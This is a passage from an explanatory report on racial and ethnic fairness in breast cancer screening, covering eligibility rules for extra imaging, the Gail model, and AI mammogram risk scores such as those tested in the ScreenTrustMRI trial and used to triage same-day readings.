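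These figures do not clearly show that the Pennsylvania rule is unfair, because White women had more missed cancers (1.2 per 1,000 compared with 0.4), so an equal share of scans would probably not bring an equal benefit. However, Mahmoud and colleagues' count includes only 17 cases, and they note that other recent research found the highest rates of missed cancer in Black women. They also note that the Gail model may underestimate risk in Black women, and Gastounioti and colleagues' results give a strong reason to doubt the model in this group.

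A fairer eligibility rule would not by itself remove differences in care between racial and ethnic groups. *The impact of breast density notification on psychosocial outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes studies of care after a mammogram showed dense breasts. In one American study, doctors ordered extra imaging for 45% of White women, 15% of Black women and 10% of Hispanic women, and the difference remained after adjustment for density, insurance and family history. In another, Asian, Black and Hispanic women were all less likely than White women to have an MRI after a density law took effect. A third, in Western Australia, found no ethnic difference in the use of ultrasound.

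### AI scores as a gateway to extra imaging

A programme can also use an AI score to choose women for MRI. ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomised trial published in *The Lancet* on November 30, 2026, tested this approach. The researchers ran AISmartDensity, software that estimates risk from the mammogram, on women whose screening was clear, then compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 women the software rated as high risk.

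In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026), the main outcome was early detection failure, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, it occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women who had MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 who did not. If the two groups were the same size, that is about 3 women with MRI and 17 without. One failure was avoided for about every 47 women in the MRI group.

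In ScreenTrustMRI, MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women. It prevented 4.1 per 1,000 in the earlier Dutch trial DENSE, which offered MRI only to women with extremely dense breasts. The AI score seems to have picked out women with more to gain, at every density. The comparison is indirect because the trials took place in different countries and neither randomised women between selection by AI score and selection by density. ScreenTrustMRI also could not show whether MRI prevented deaths, which would take much longer follow-up.

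An AI score could be fairer than a density rule because it can select women with fatty breasts. Results from Philadelphia support this, as the AI tool there ranked Black women about as well as White women and the Gail model did not. But a score that relies heavily on density would still favour groups with denser breasts. In Rothwell and colleagues' British comparison, the tool DL-1 picked out a much larger share of future cancers in dense breasts than in non-dense ones, while DL-2 did about equally well in both.

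If both tools kept their British rates in the United States, and if women with future cancers had the same density mix as other women in their group, DL-1 would select 45% of the future cancers in Asian women and 39% of those in Black women. DL-2 would select about 37% to 38% in both groups. DL-2 would therefore be better for equal sensitivity, but DL-1 would find more cancers in both groups.

Some clinics use AI scores to decide who gets results sooner, rather than who gets another kind of scan. HealthDay (2026) reported that staff at a safety-net facility in the United States ran Mirai on each screening mammogram as it came in and offered women with scores in the top 10% an immediate reading, with same-day further tests if needed. A delay in diagnosis can matter most to women who would struggle to return for a second visit, so this use could help groups with poor access to care even if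 the score ranked their risk no more accurately than that of other groups.

Checking a gateway for fairness takes a lot of data because the check depends on cancers that mammograms missed. At the rate of missed cancers among Black women in Philadelphia, collecting 150 of them would take about 340,000 mammograms.
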